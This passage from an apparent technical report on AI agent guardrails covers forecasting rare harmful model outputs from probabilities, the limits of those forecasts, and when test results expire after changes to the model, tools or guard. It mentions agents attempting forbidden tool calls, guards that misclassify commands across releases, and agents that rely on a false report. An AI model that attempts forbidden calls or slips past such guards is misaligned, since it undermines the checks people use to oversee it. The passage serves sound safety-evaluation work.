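Böhme's method counts discrete events, whereas *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from probabilities, which are informative even when the event never happens. A model that answers a request safely 100 times may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it badly. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for each request in a small test set, then forecast how high it will be for the worst request in a much larger set.

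They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, they assume a straight-line relationship:

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line. In tests on harmful chemical and biological questions, it used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

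With a deterministic guardrail, only the model's output is uncertain. If a tester knows that the guard wrongly allows a certain form of call, the method from Jones and colleagues could forecast how likely the worst customer request is to produce that form. The method can't find unknown faults, and they tested it on written answers and multiple-choice questions, not tool calls.

A fault can also matter even if any single request is unlikely to trigger it. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the bad call, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will.

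The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests received in use, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues checked the method for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Estimating the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. In one experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests.

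### When a result expires

Every bound in this section applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools, agent software and guardrail. When any part of that combination changes, the calls come from a new distribution, and the error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For example, if an update gives 0.1% of calls a form that never occurred before, a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1 in 1,000.

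Small changes to the tools can change a test's result. He and colleagues removed one cue from the airline's tools that encouraged agents to reread a reservation after changing it. With the cue, agents saw the evidence against the false report in time in 54 of 115 runs and relied on the report in 76. Without it, they never saw the evidence in time and relied on the report in all 115 runs.

The guardrail can also change. Taneja and Weber found that their gate classified some commands differently from one release to the next, and they report all their figures for a single version.

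Not every change requires starting again, because a deterministic guard repeats its decisions and some old results remain valid.

| What changed | What remains valid | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The guard's decisions on recorded calls | The forms of the new calls, how often the agent attempts forbidden ones, and what it does after a refusal |
| A tool or its schema | Decisions that don't involve that tool | The expected decisions for that tool, and whether the guard and the tool interpret its arguments the same way |
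| Agent software | The guard's decisions on recorded calls | Whether every call still reaches the guard with its full state, and the new mix of calls |
| Guard code or policy | The recorded calls, as test inputs | Every decision, by replay, followed by live runs wherever a decision changed |

After a model update, a developer can first sort a sample of new calls by form. If the forms are the same and only their shares have changed, reweighting the old results may be enough. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of future calls whose forms aren't in the sample. If six forms occur exactly once in 3,000 new calls, that share is about 0.2%, or more if the calls come from only a few runs. At a million calls a day, the reweighted results provide no evidence about roughly 2,000 of them.
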